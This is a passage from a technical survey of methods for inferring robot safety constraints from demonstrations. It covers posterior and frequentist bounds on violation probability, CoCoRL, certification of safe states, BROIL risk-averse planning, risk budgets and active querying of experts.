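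A safe policy may produce no violations at all, which does not prove that its violation probability is zero. If the true posterior value is $v$, the probability of no violations in $N$ independent samples is $(1-v)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $v$ that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1 - v)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If none of 1,000 samples violates the constraint, the limit is 0.30%, because a higher violation probability would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. One violation would raise the limit to 0.47%. Reaching a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 samples without a violation, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. Axelrod and colleagues also object to sampling for very small risks, because the work it needs tends to grow with $1/\epsilon$, whereas the work needed by their shadow method grows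 with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$.

The samples must be independent in both the constraint set and the run. Drawing 10 constraint sets and simulating 100 runs with each gives 1,000 results, but if the policy and environment are deterministic, all 100 runs with the same set are identical. That leaves only 10 independent samples, and the limit is 26% instead of 0.3%. Neighbouring samples in an MCMC chain are correlated, which is a milder version of the same problem. If 1,000 of them carry as much information as 100 independent ones, the limit is about 3%.

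The 0.3% limit accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong prior, a wrong model of the expert or a chain that has not explored the whole posterior. In the earlier example of a passage blocked by a wall in one of two places, each cell had a 10% prior chance of being forbidden, and a short chain would probably find only one of the walls. Suppose a new task starts between the two places and crosses a single cell where the missed wall might be. The violation probability estimated from 1,000 of the chain's samples would be about 10%, with an upper limit of about 12%. Under the full posterior, the probability is about 55%.

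## What a posterior bound on safety guarantees

A violation probability is an average over possible constraint sets, even when sampling error is negligible. A robot works in one building with one set of constraints, so a 95% posterior bound gives a weaker assurance about that building than it appears to. Stronger guarantees exist, but they replace the prior with other assumptions and often restrict the robot more.

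### Coverage averaged over the prior

Imagine drawing a constraint set $C$ from the prior, letting an expert who obeys $C$ produce demonstrations, and computing a 95% bound from them. Whatever the demonstrations are, the bound holds with a posterior probability of at least 0.95, so it holds in at least 95% of all such draws. Grouping the draws by constraint set gives

$$\sum_C P(C)\,P(\text{bound holds} \mid C) \ge 0.95$$

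The factor $P(\text{bound holds} \mid C)$ is the bound's coverage under $C$, the share of possible demonstrations for which the bound is correct when $C$ is the true constraint set. For a credible bound, only the average coverage, weighted by the prior, has to reach 0.95, whereas a frequentist bound must have coverage of at least 0.95 under every constraint set, however improbable.

Suppose a cell has a prior probability of 0.05 of being forbidden, and the demonstrations carry no information about it. The posterior probability is then also 0.05, so a method with a 5% tolerance classifies the cell as safe. Across 1,000 buildings drawn from the prior, this classification is correct in the 950 or so where the cell is allowed and wrong in the rest, however many demonstrations the expert provides. Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 0.95, but the bound gives no protection in the buildings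 where the cell is forbidden.

Only a more cautious method can avoid this problem. The demonstrations look the same whether the cell is forbidden or open, so any method must classify the cell as safe equally often in both cases. A method that is wrong at most 5% of the time in the 50 dangerous buildings can therefore classify the cell as safe at most 5% of the time in the 950 harmless ones.

More demonstrations help only if they are informative. In the three-route example, an expert with every route open takes the short route on 66.5% of trips, so five trips have a 99.6% chance of proving that x is allowed. The same expert would take the route through cell z, worth only 2, about once in 4,500 trips. Doubling the odds that z is forbidden would take about 3,100 trips that all avoid z.

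The average is also accurate only if the prior is. If 20% of such cells are forbidden in real buildings, the "95% safe" verdict is wrong 20% of the time, and uninformative demonstrations cannot correct it. Experiments often miss both problems because they draw the true answer from the distribution the method assumes. Brown and Niekum's 98% accuracy and the quadrotor results of Chou and colleagues are averages of this kind. A harder test would fix a constraint set in which an unvisited cell is forbidden, generate many sets of demonstrations, and count how often the bound holds.

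### Why rewards are less affected

Credible bounds on policy loss have the same weakness in principle, but shared features reduce it. Brown and Niekum's grids had 81 cells and eight features, so each feature covered about ten cells. If features are scattered at random and an expert visits 20 cells, a given feature appears in at least one of them with probability 0.93. Evidence about that feature's weight applies to every unvisited cell with that feature. When each cell has its own constraint indicator, the expert's visits to other cells provide no evidence about an unvisited one.

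Mistakes in a bound also tend to do less harm than mistakes in a constraint estimate. If the true loss is 0.27 and the bound is 0.25, the bound has failed, but someone who relied on it is only slightly worse off than expected. If a constraint estimate is correct for 80 of 81 cells, a robot that relies on it can still cross the remaining forbidden cell on every run.

Constraints can share features too. If the rule concerns grass in general, one safe trip across grass shows that all grass is allowed. This inference is useful when the features are right, but a grassy cell might contain a hole that no feature describes, and for a safety constraint that unusual cell may matter most. Reward inference can fail in the same way, as it did when Bayesian REX overvalued idle play on Seaquest.

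### A confidence level learned from demonstrations

Subramanian and colleagues, in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the low quantile of a Beta distribution, as described earlier, to aim for a constraint that is strict enough at a chosen confidence level. A neural network compares a trajectory $\tau$ with each demonstration and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "safe" and "unsafe". Adding up the votes and adding 1 to each total gives the parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ of the distribution over $\phi(\tau)$, the share of people who would judge $\tau$ safe. For a confidence level $\kappa$, the estimate $\phi^*(\tau)$ is the $1-\kappa$ quantile:

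$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = \kappa, \qquad \phi(\tau) \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$$

If $\tau$ gets eight full safe votes and no unsafe ones, the estimate falls from 0.875 at 70% confidence to 0.717 at 95%, so a higher confidence level gives a stricter constraint.

Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise

$$\prod_{\tau \in D} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\phi^*(\tau)}{Z}$$

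where $Z$ sums the same numerator over all trajectories. This raises the estimate for the expert's trajectories relative to other rewarding ones. The method then looks for a policy that earns a high reward while satisfying the estimated constraint, and alternates between the two steps.

The confidence level lacks a clear statistical meaning because the votes are outputs of the network rather than independent human judgements, and training uses only the chosen quantile. With 150 demonstrations, that quantile can take any value from about 0.001 to 0.985 at 90% confidence, and from about 0.008 to 0.998 at 30%. A flexible enough network could therefore learn nearly the same constraint at both levels by changing its votes. The paper does not prove that this can't happen, so the stated confidence depends on what the network learns.

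The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with noisy movement and on two driving tasks based on recorded highway traffic, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate was below 30% for every robot except Biased Pendulum, a pole-balancing task on which all the methods struggled. At 80% confidence, it was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, again except on Biased Pendulum. The agent also earned more reward with more demonstrations. On a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

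These tests compare two different quantities: confidence, which is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, and the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break the true constraint. Suppose the learned constraint is too loose in 60% of experiments, and the resulting policies break the true constraint in a third of their runs. The average violation rate is then 20%, which is below 30% even though the learned constraint is strict enough in only 40% of experiments. A direct test of 70% confidence would compare each learned constraint with the true one and count how many are at least as strict.

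Subramanian and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning whether trajectories predicted to have an 80% chance of being feasible are feasible about 80% of the time. On 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories, their method had a smaller calibration error than Variational ICRL in four of the five robot environments and a similar error on Biased Pendulum. However, a cautious lower bound should usually be below the true fraction, so good calibration does not confirm the chosen confidence level.

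The method cannot guarantee that a policy obeys the true constraint, but a user can raise its confidence level to get more cautious behaviour. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations.

Proving a confidence level requires a different kind of evidence. By the calculation used earlier for posterior samples, 59 independent safe runs of a fixed policy show with 95% confidence that its violation rate is at most 5%. This requires no prior, but the policy must be run before it is known to be safe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses another frequentist tool, conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples so that a new example falls on the correct side with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It is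 also an average across situations, so it can fail consistently for a rare kind of situation.

### Mixing safe demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that uses neither a prior nor a model of the expert's mistakes. It requires several demonstrators who obey the same soft constraints but may have different goals. The goals, the costs, the limits and even the number of constraints can be unknown.

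The method relies on cost being additive. Like expected reward, a policy's expected cost is then $c^\top\mu(\pi)$, where $c$ lists the cost of each feature. Suppose two policies both keep this cost within a limit $\epsilon$. An agent that follows $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise has an expected cost of

$$p\,c^\top\mu(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,c^\top\mu(\pi_2) \le \epsilon$$

This is true for any costs and any limit, so every mixture of safe demonstrations is safe. Any other policy whose feature counts match a mixture's is also safe, because it has the same expected cost. CoCoRL finds the convex set of all feature counts that mixtures can produce and searches it for the policy that earns the most reward in the new task.

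In the three-route example, suppose one demonstrator takes the short route 20% of the time and the middle route 80%, while another always takes the long route. A new task has rewards of 10, 5 and 8 for the short, middle and long routes. If the only constraint is a 20% limit on trips through x, the best policy takes the short route 20% of the time and the long route 80%, earning 8.4 on average. No mixture of the two demonstrators produces that policy, so CoCoRL always takes the long route and earns 8.

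CoCoRL gives up the missing 0.4 because the better policy could be unsafe. The demonstrations are consistent with a cost of 1 for the short route, a cost of 0.2 for the long route, and a limit of 0.2. In that case, both demonstrators would have a cost of exactly 0.2, but the better policy would have a cost of 0.36. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the convex set, some combination of goals and constraints makes every demonstrator optimal and that policy unsafe, so no larger set can be certified as safe without further assumptions.

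The guarantee does not limit the probability of a violation. Suppose a demonstrator enters a forbidden area in 1% of runs and stays for ten steps each time, while another policy enters it in 10% of runs for one step. Ignoring discounting, both average 0.1 forbidden steps per run, so they could have the same feature counts. Yet the second policy is ten times as likely to break the constraint. A hard constraint avoids this problem if the features record visits to each state, because an average of zero visits means no run enters the area.

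With one feature per state, CoCoRL can never enter a state that every demonstrator avoided. Broader features can let it enter such states, but this is safe only if the true cost depends on those features alone. All the demonstrations must also be safe, because CoCoRL would include an unsafe demonstrator's policy in the certified set.

Estimating feature counts from a finite number of runs adds sampling error. Lindner and colleagues give a frequentist bound on how far a certified policy might exceed the true limit. With eight features, two constraints, ten demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the excess below 0.1 with 95% confidence would require about 24,000 runs from each demonstrator. A more cautious version of the method builds the safe set from confidence intervals to remove the excess, but it can take more computation and be too restrictive.

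In practice, the method worked with much less data. On 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times on average, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe. They remained safe when the goals changed, and when constraints learned in an environment with 20% random moves were applied to one with none. Three methods based on maximum entropy IRL learned unsafe policies, although one was given the demonstrators' rewards.

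The driving test used a simulated four-way intersection. CoCoRL learned constraints from cars turning left and right, then applied them to a car going straight. In a separate test, it applied constraints learned among defensive drivers to driving among aggressive ones. Every policy it found within the convex set was safe, and about 200 demonstrations were enough for high rewards. By comparison, under the theory for optimal demonstrators, a 95% chance of losing no reward would require about 15,200 demonstrations when the true safe set has 100 corners.

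With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the set, so the car stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. The researchers already knew that this default was safe, but stopping might not be safe on a motorway.

### Certifying states that every consistent constraint allows

A third approach keeps every constraint that could explain the demonstrations and certifies a state as safe only if all of them allow it. If the assumptions hold, the true constraint is one of these, so every certified state is certain to be safe, rather than safe with, say, 95% probability.

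In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the expert's cost function is known and that each demonstration is optimal or within a known factor of optimal. Any path with a lower cost than the optimum must then cross a forbidden cell. They tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region and counted how many of the 33.6 million possible constraint sets remained consistent with the data.

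| Demonstrations | Consistent sets, using safe paths alone | Consistent sets, also using cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations covered 17 cells. Six of the other eight must be forbidden, because the demonstrator avoided higher-reward paths through them. The last two cells are like p and q in the earlier shortcut example. At least one must be forbidden, but no task has a higher-reward path through only one of them, so no further demonstration can distinguish between the three remaining constraint sets.

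On a grid where each cell is independent, only cells that the expert visited can be certified as safe, because an extra forbidden cell anywhere else would never contradict the data. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) certifies more states by assuming a shape for the forbidden region, such as a box with unknown edges. To check a state, a solver assumes that it is forbidden and looks for edges that fit all the data. If there are none, the state is safe. If no edges fit when the state is assumed to be allowed, it is forbidden. If edges fit under both assumptions, the answer is "unsure".

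The assumed shape of the forbidden region now supplies much of the information that a prior would. For example, a robot may park anywhere along a 10-metre wall except in forbidden places. The demonstrations show that parking is safe at 2 and 6 metres and forbidden at 4 metres. If we assume the forbidden region is a single interval, we can certify everything up to 2 metres and beyond 6 metres as safe. That certificate is wrong if there is also a forbidden interval between 8 and 9 metres. Allowing two intervals would prevent the mistake, but we could then certify only the two places where the robot has already parked.

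Chou and colleagues prove that the certificates are correct if the model has at least as many boxes as the true region needs, but may be wrong if it has fewer. Demonstrations alone cannot provide a safe upper limit on the number of boxes, because there may always be an obstacle that no demonstration had to avoid. In a test with a U-shaped region that needed three boxes, two boxes fitted the first two demonstrations, and the method marked some safe places as forbidden. The third demonstration forced it to add another box, and the errors disappeared.

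When the assumed shape of the constraint was correct, the method learned limits on the position and orientation of a robot arm's hand from only seven optimal demonstrations, and limits on a quadrotor's rotation from only two, without certifying any state wrongly. With five imperfect human demonstrations of the arm task, it slightly overestimated the forbidden region.

For those human demonstrations, the method treated a path as unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. This is a strong assumption about human skill. If the best safe path has 80% of the demonstration's cost, the method will treat some safe paths as unsafe. The true constraint may then not fit the data, and the proof no longer applies.

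In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) weaken two assumptions. Each demonstration only has to be locally optimal, as in their Bayesian method, and the cost function may have unknown parameters. The guarantee still requires a suitable set of candidate shapes.

### Acting outside the certified region

A robot often cannot finish a new task while staying inside the certified region. Chou and colleagues make this objection to their own earlier work, noting that the region can be tiny or disconnected. Qadri and colleagues add that labelling every cell correctly can be impractical when there are many state variables. Dividing each of the 12 variables in a quadrotor model into ten intervals would produce a trillion cells.

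To measure how much this caution worsens performance, Chou and colleagues simulated a quadrotor crossing a maze. Five demonstrations showed that there were five obstacles but revealed little about their size. A planner that used only certified space had a control cost of 6.29, while one that used a posterior over the obstacles averaged 1.28. An optimistic planner that ignored the posterior had a control cost of 5.51 because the quadrotor explored a likely dead end.

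The true obstacles were drawn from the same posterior that the Bayesian planner used, which favours that planner. The quadrotor also had a sensor with a range of two metres and avoided states from which a collision would be inevitable, so it could change course before hitting an obstacle that the posterior had wrong. The sensor and the avoidance rule therefore provided much of the safety, while the posterior made the route efficient.

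Another of their tests had no such protection. A robot arm moved around a shelf that the planner had modelled as a single box, and hit a second box that was not in the model. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the planner added another and found a new route. A certificate based on one box would have been wrong in the same way. The Bayesian planner could correct its model, but only after the arm had hit the obstacle.

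*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains the agent to assign lower values, on average, to actions in states outside the demonstrations than to demonstrated actions. The agent therefore prefers familiar behaviour, but can still look for actions that lead back to safety if it reaches an unfamiliar state. This approach lies between certification and a full posterior, and provides neither a safety certificate nor a probability of violating the constraints.

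A posterior can also rank the risks that a certificate leaves open. In the three-route example with z added, suppose the expert sometimes makes mistakes and takes the long route once. Certification covers only the long route, and it gives x, y and z the same answer of "unsure". The posterior distinguishes them:

| Cell | Posterior with a 10% prior | Posterior with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.290 | 0.858 |
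| y | 0.176 | 0.757 |
| z | 0.100 | 0.5005 |

This ranking is useful if the long route closes and the robot has to take one of the others. The order is the same under both priors, although the probabilities differ by a factor of three to five. The order would change if the prior treated the cells differently, for example because z is next to a cliff.

The probabilities for x and y have moved well away from their priors, so they reflect evidence from the expert's choice. The probability for z comes almost entirely from its prior. Reporting the prior and posterior probabilities for each uncertified cell on a route would show which parts of a safety bound come from the demonstrations and which were assumed.

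## Choosing policies and requesting demonstrations under constraint uncertainty

When the posterior leaves it uncertain whether some cells are constrained, a robot can choose a policy that limits the risk or ask the expert for more evidence. Methods for both exist for unknown rewards. When the constraints are unknown instead, the planning methods can lead the robot to break a constraint deliberately, and the robot has to ask about different cells than it would for unknown rewards.

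### Planning for the worst rewards in the posterior

A planner with many sampled rewards could maximise the average return, but that ignores how bad the unlucky cases are. It could instead maximise the return under the single worst sample, but then one improbable reward can determine the whole policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL, which maximises

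$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^\pi] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[V_R^\pi]$$

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of the posterior. With 2,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the average of the 100 lowest returns. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 maximises the posterior mean, and setting it to 0 maximises CVaR.

The Value-at-Risk of the same returns would give the return at the edge of those 100 cases without reflecting how bad the rest are. Maximising it under uncertain rewards is also NP-hard, according to a proof cited by Brown and colleagues, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem.

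CVaR avoids this difficulty because return is linear in state visits. Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers must satisfy a flow equation, under which the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the equation correspond to a policy. The return under a sampled reward $R_i$ is $\sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\,u(s,a)$, and with $M$ equally weighted samples,

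$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\sigma,\,y}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\right), \quad y_i \ge \sigma - V_{R_i}^\pi, \quad y_i \ge 0$$

Each $y_i$ is the amount by which the return under sample $i$ falls short of a level $\sigma$ that the solver chooses. The objective and all conditions are linear, so the problem is a linear program. BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaced the linear program with gradient steps, which extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

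One of the original tests used an ageing machine with four stages of wear and no demonstrations. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, which grew as the machine aged. The policy with the lowest average cost never replaced any parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes did so in the second and third.

The other test used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The policy with the best average return took a shortcut through red cells. With full caution ($\lambda = 0$), the policy still crossed a red cell, because white cells might also be penalized and the detour crossed more of them. At this setting, the agent avoided red cells only when BROIL measured each return relative to the expert's.

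Crossing one red cell is sensible if red cells only reduce the reward. But if the expert had avoided them because they were forbidden, the policy BROIL produced at its most cautious setting for return would have broken the rule. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

### Limiting violations across sampled constraint sets

With a known nominal reward, the planner can maximise that reward and put a limit on violations instead. A natural limit requires the policy to be safe under at least 90% of the sampled constraint sets. Each set $C_i$ then needs a yes-or-no variable $z_i$, which is 1 if the planner gives up on safety under that set:

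$$\sum_{s \in C_i} N^\pi(s) \le \eta + H z_i, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i \le 0.1, \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $N^\pi(s)$ is the expected undiscounted number of visits to $s$, $H$ is the maximum length of a run, and $\eta$ is a small allowance for accidents. When $z_i$ is 1, the first condition has no effect, because a run cannot spend more than $H$ steps in $C_i$.

The yes-or-no variables turn the linear program into a mixed-integer program, and exact solvers may need time that grows exponentially with the number of distinct sampled sets. Allowing fractional values would make the problem linear again, but setting every $z_i$ to 0.1 would then satisfy the second condition and let the agent spend a tenth of its time in forbidden states under every sampled set.

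The upper bound from expected visits is much easier to use. If $p(s)$ is the posterior probability that $s$ is forbidden, the limit is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,N^\pi(s) \le 0.1$$

This adds one linear condition, however many samples there are, so planning remains a linear program.

### A risk budget in the three-route example

Return to the posterior after one trip along the long route, with a uniform prior. Cell x is forbidden with probability 0.8585 and cell y with probability 0.757. If the agent takes the short, middle and long routes with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $1-a-b$, the planner has to solve

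$$\max_{a,b \ge 0}\; 8 + 2a + b \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.8585\,a + 0.757\,b \le 0.1, \quad a + b \le 1$$

The short route earns 2 more than the long one for a risk of 0.8585, or 2.33 per unit of risk. The middle route earns 1 more for a risk of 0.757, or 1.32 per unit. The best plan therefore uses the whole risk budget of 0.1 on the short route, taking it on 0.1 / 0.8585 = 11.6% of trips and the long route on the rest. This raises the average reward to 8.23, from 8 for always taking the long route.

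This plan is within the limit, yet it regularly uses the route most likely to be forbidden. The problem comes from averaging over runs, which treats a certain violation on occasional runs the same as uncertainty about the constraint. The expected-visits bound is not the cause. It is exact here because each route crosses at most one uncertain cell, once.

Over ten trips, the plan has a 61% chance of at least one violation. More demonstrations do not fix this, because even when the posterior is certain that both cells are forbidden, the best plan takes the short route on exactly 10% of trips and earns 8.2. The limit is then a soft constraint with a known cost function and a budget of 0.1, although the expert was obeying a hard constraint.

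One advantage of the budget over a fixed penalty is that it still limits the agent when rewards rise. If the short route's reward rose from 10 to 1,000, an agent with a fixed penalty of 5 would take that route every time, while the budgeted agent would still take it on only 11.6% of trips.

The mixed-integer version removes most of the risk. Both cells are forbidden with probability 0.677, so the planner cannot ignore that constraint set without exceeding its 10% allowance. With $\eta = 0.01$, it can take the short route on at most 1% of trips and earns 8.02. With $\eta = 0$, it always takes the long route.

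A planner can also use BROIL's treatment of worst cases and limit the average expected visits over the worst 10% of sampled sets. The problem is still a linear program because expected visits to each set are linear in $u$. In the example, both cells are forbidden in all of the worst 10%, so a limit of 0.1 allows the short route on 10% of trips, whatever the exact probability of x.

This limit is stricter than one on the overall average, but unlike the yes-or-no variables, it provides no way to ignore a few improbable sets. Lowering it to zero rules out every state that appears in any sampled set. With 1,000 samples and a 10% prior on each cell, that would rule out nearly every cell the expert did not visit.

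Forbidding the agent to randomise also prevents the gamble when the environment is deterministic. Every run from the same start is then identical, so a 10% limit on one run is also a 10% limit on the whole deployment. However, restricting the agent to one action in each state again requires yes-or-no variables.

### Robust policies from BICRL's posterior

Papadimitriou and colleagues list robust policy optimisation as one use of BICRL's posterior. Each BICRL sample defines an ordinary reward with a penalty, so BROIL can use the samples without change and needs no binary variables.

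The result then depends on the penalty, which a careful expert's demonstrations do not determine. In the three-route example, BROIL takes the long route for any $\lambda$ if the penalty is fixed above 2.33. When the options are closer in value, the choice can depend on the prior. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 more than a safe route and is forbidden with probability 0.05. If the posterior over the penalty is flat from 0 to 20, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and a planner that maximises the mean takes the shortcut. If the posterior is flat from 0 to 100, the expected penalty is 2.5 and the same planner avoids the shortcut.

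### Requesting demonstrations for an unknown reward

If every sufficiently safe policy earns too little reward, more demonstrations may help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) introduces ActiveVaR, which uses the bound on policy loss to decide what to ask. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward and computes a high quantile of that policy's loss from each starting state. The robot asks the expert which action to take in the state with the highest quantile, then updates the posterior. It stops asking when every quantile is below a chosen threshold. In another version, the robot acts from the selected state and the expert marks the good and bad parts of its path.

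ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than random questions on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features. In a separate grid with a barrier, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. An older method, which chooses paths to critique by estimating how much information each would provide, learned more per question but took 866 seconds to choose each path, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

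ActiveVaR also did better than querying the expert in the states where its action was hardest to predict. In one small example, every route from the right side of a grid passed through a blue cell. The expert's action there was uncertain, but knowing it would not have helped the robot avoid blue. ActiveVaR instead chose a state next to a yellow cell, where a wrong action could greatly reduce the robot's reward.

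*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that ActiveVaR can ask too early on a path. Suppose a robot faces two choices in sequence, the first gaining or losing 2 and the second gaining or losing 10, and does not know which action is better at either point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential loss is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, the answer lowers its expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second choice would lower it to 1.

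The paper's own method evaluates the loss from each choice separately. It selects the question expected to reveal the most about whether the policy's actions are correct, nearly correct or wrong. As long as no policy meets the target, at least one question is guaranteed to provide a minimum amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the expected number of questions is also finite.

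In the 100-state problem described earlier, the guaranteed minimum is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per question (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the initial uncertainty could be as high as 1,318 nats. Dividing that uncertainty by the guaranteed minimum gives the 1.5 trillion demonstrations mentioned there.

Experiments on 16 random versions of each grid were much more encouraging. On 10-by-10 grids with two starting states, a variant of the method that weights frequently visited states more heavily reached zero true loss by the 50th question. Without the weighting, the method performed about as well as ActiveVaR. The two also performed similarly on 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, so ActiveVaR's early questions seem to be a minor problem in practice.

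### What a demonstration reveals about a constraint

Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose active learning with BICRL's posterior. The simplest counterpart of ActiveVaR would request a demonstration from the state where the current policy is most likely to violate the constraint. This works for a policy that takes risks, but a robot that always takes the long route would never request a demonstration, even though x might be open and crossing it would earn 2 more reward.

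To learn whether a cell is forbidden, the robot has to ask for an action at a state where the expert can choose between entering the cell and avoiding it. A penalty for being in a cell lowers the value of every action there by the same amount, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann likelihood. An action demonstrated in the cell itself can therefore reveal whether the cell is forbidden only if the agent might return to it.

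The nominal reward then determines how informative the demonstration is. Suppose the robot can choose a task with two routes, one through cell z and one known to be safe. The constraint is hard, the temperature is 1, and z is forbidden with probability 0.5. The table shows what one demonstration is expected to reveal.

| Reward of z's route minus safe route | Chance that the expert crosses z | Probability z is forbidden if the expert avoids it | Expected information (bits) |
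|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.893 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.97 |

The first row matches the original example, where z's route is worth 2 and the safe route is worth 8. Changing the rewards so that z's route is worth 5 more than the safe route makes a single demonstration nearly as informative as a direct answer.

If the expert never breaks the rule, crossing z proves that z is allowed, however little the expert gained by crossing. If the expert would cross a forbidden z on 5% of trips, a crossing in the third row lowers the probability that z is forbidden to 0.054 instead of zero. Avoiding z is strong evidence that it is forbidden only when the route through z was clearly better.

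One demonstration can also show that many cells are safe. If each cell has an independent 5% chance of being forbidden, a route through 13 of them is completely open with probability 0.51. When that route is much better than any other, the expert is about equally likely to take it or avoid it, so the choice is very informative. If the expert takes the route, all 13 cells are safe. If not, at least one is forbidden, and the probability for each cell rises to about 0.10. If each cell instead had a 50% chance of being forbidden, the route would almost certainly be blocked, and asking about one cell would be far more informative than requesting a demonstration.

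The guarantee for reward questions still applies if the constraint is a penalty of known size and the expert fits the Boltzmann model. But it covers only the loss in the current task, so the robot may meet the target without learning anything about z. *Provably Efficient Exploration In Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee aimed at constraints. It analyses how errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy affect the set of costs that could explain the expert, and uses this analysis to design two efficient exploration algorithms that do not use a posterior over constraints.

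### Choosing start and goal positions

In continuous spaces, a robot can create informative tasks by choosing where a demonstration starts and ends. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this with a Gaussian process fitted to points where earlier demonstrations touched the edge of the forbidden region. They assume that the expert prefers short, smooth paths and, as in the earlier Gaussian process method, that each demonstration is locally optimal. Under these assumptions, a path that bends around an obstacle reveals the position and slope of the obstacle's edge.

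Their algorithm, GP-ACL, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several possible constraint functions from the posterior.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the posterior is most uncertain.
3. Choose start and goal positions for which the expert's best path is likely to touch the true boundary near that point.
4. Request the demonstrations and update the posterior.

Step 3 depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the edge bulges outwards, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge, so that a straight path between them would cut through it. If the edge curves inwards, placing them on a line pointing directly into the obstacle works better. The shape is unknown, so GP-ACL generates one start-goal pair for each case.

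Qiu and colleagues tested GP-ACL on a simulated wheeled vehicle with four state variables, a simulated quadrotor with twelve, and a real robot arm with seven joints. GP-ACL inferred the constraints more accurately than a baseline that used random start and goal positions. On the arm, it marked fewer safe places as forbidden and fewer forbidden places as safe. They distinguish GP-ACL from earlier active methods, including BICRL, by its ability to work in continuous spaces without examples of violations.

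### Asking about a constraint directly

A person who can say whether something is allowed may not need to demonstrate it. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study an agent that asks a user whether particular side effects are safe. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

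The best question depends on what the robot needs. In the three-route example, the long route already provides a safe policy, so a question is useful only if it might lead to more reward. Cell x is open with probability 0.142 and would add 2, for an expected gain of 0.28, while cell y is open with probability 0.243 and would add 1, for an expected gain of 0.24, so the robot should ask about x first.

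If the long route closes, the robot only needs to find one safe route, so it should ask about y first because y is more likely to be open. It would then need 1.76 questions on average to find a safe route or learn that there is none, compared with 1.86 if it started with x.
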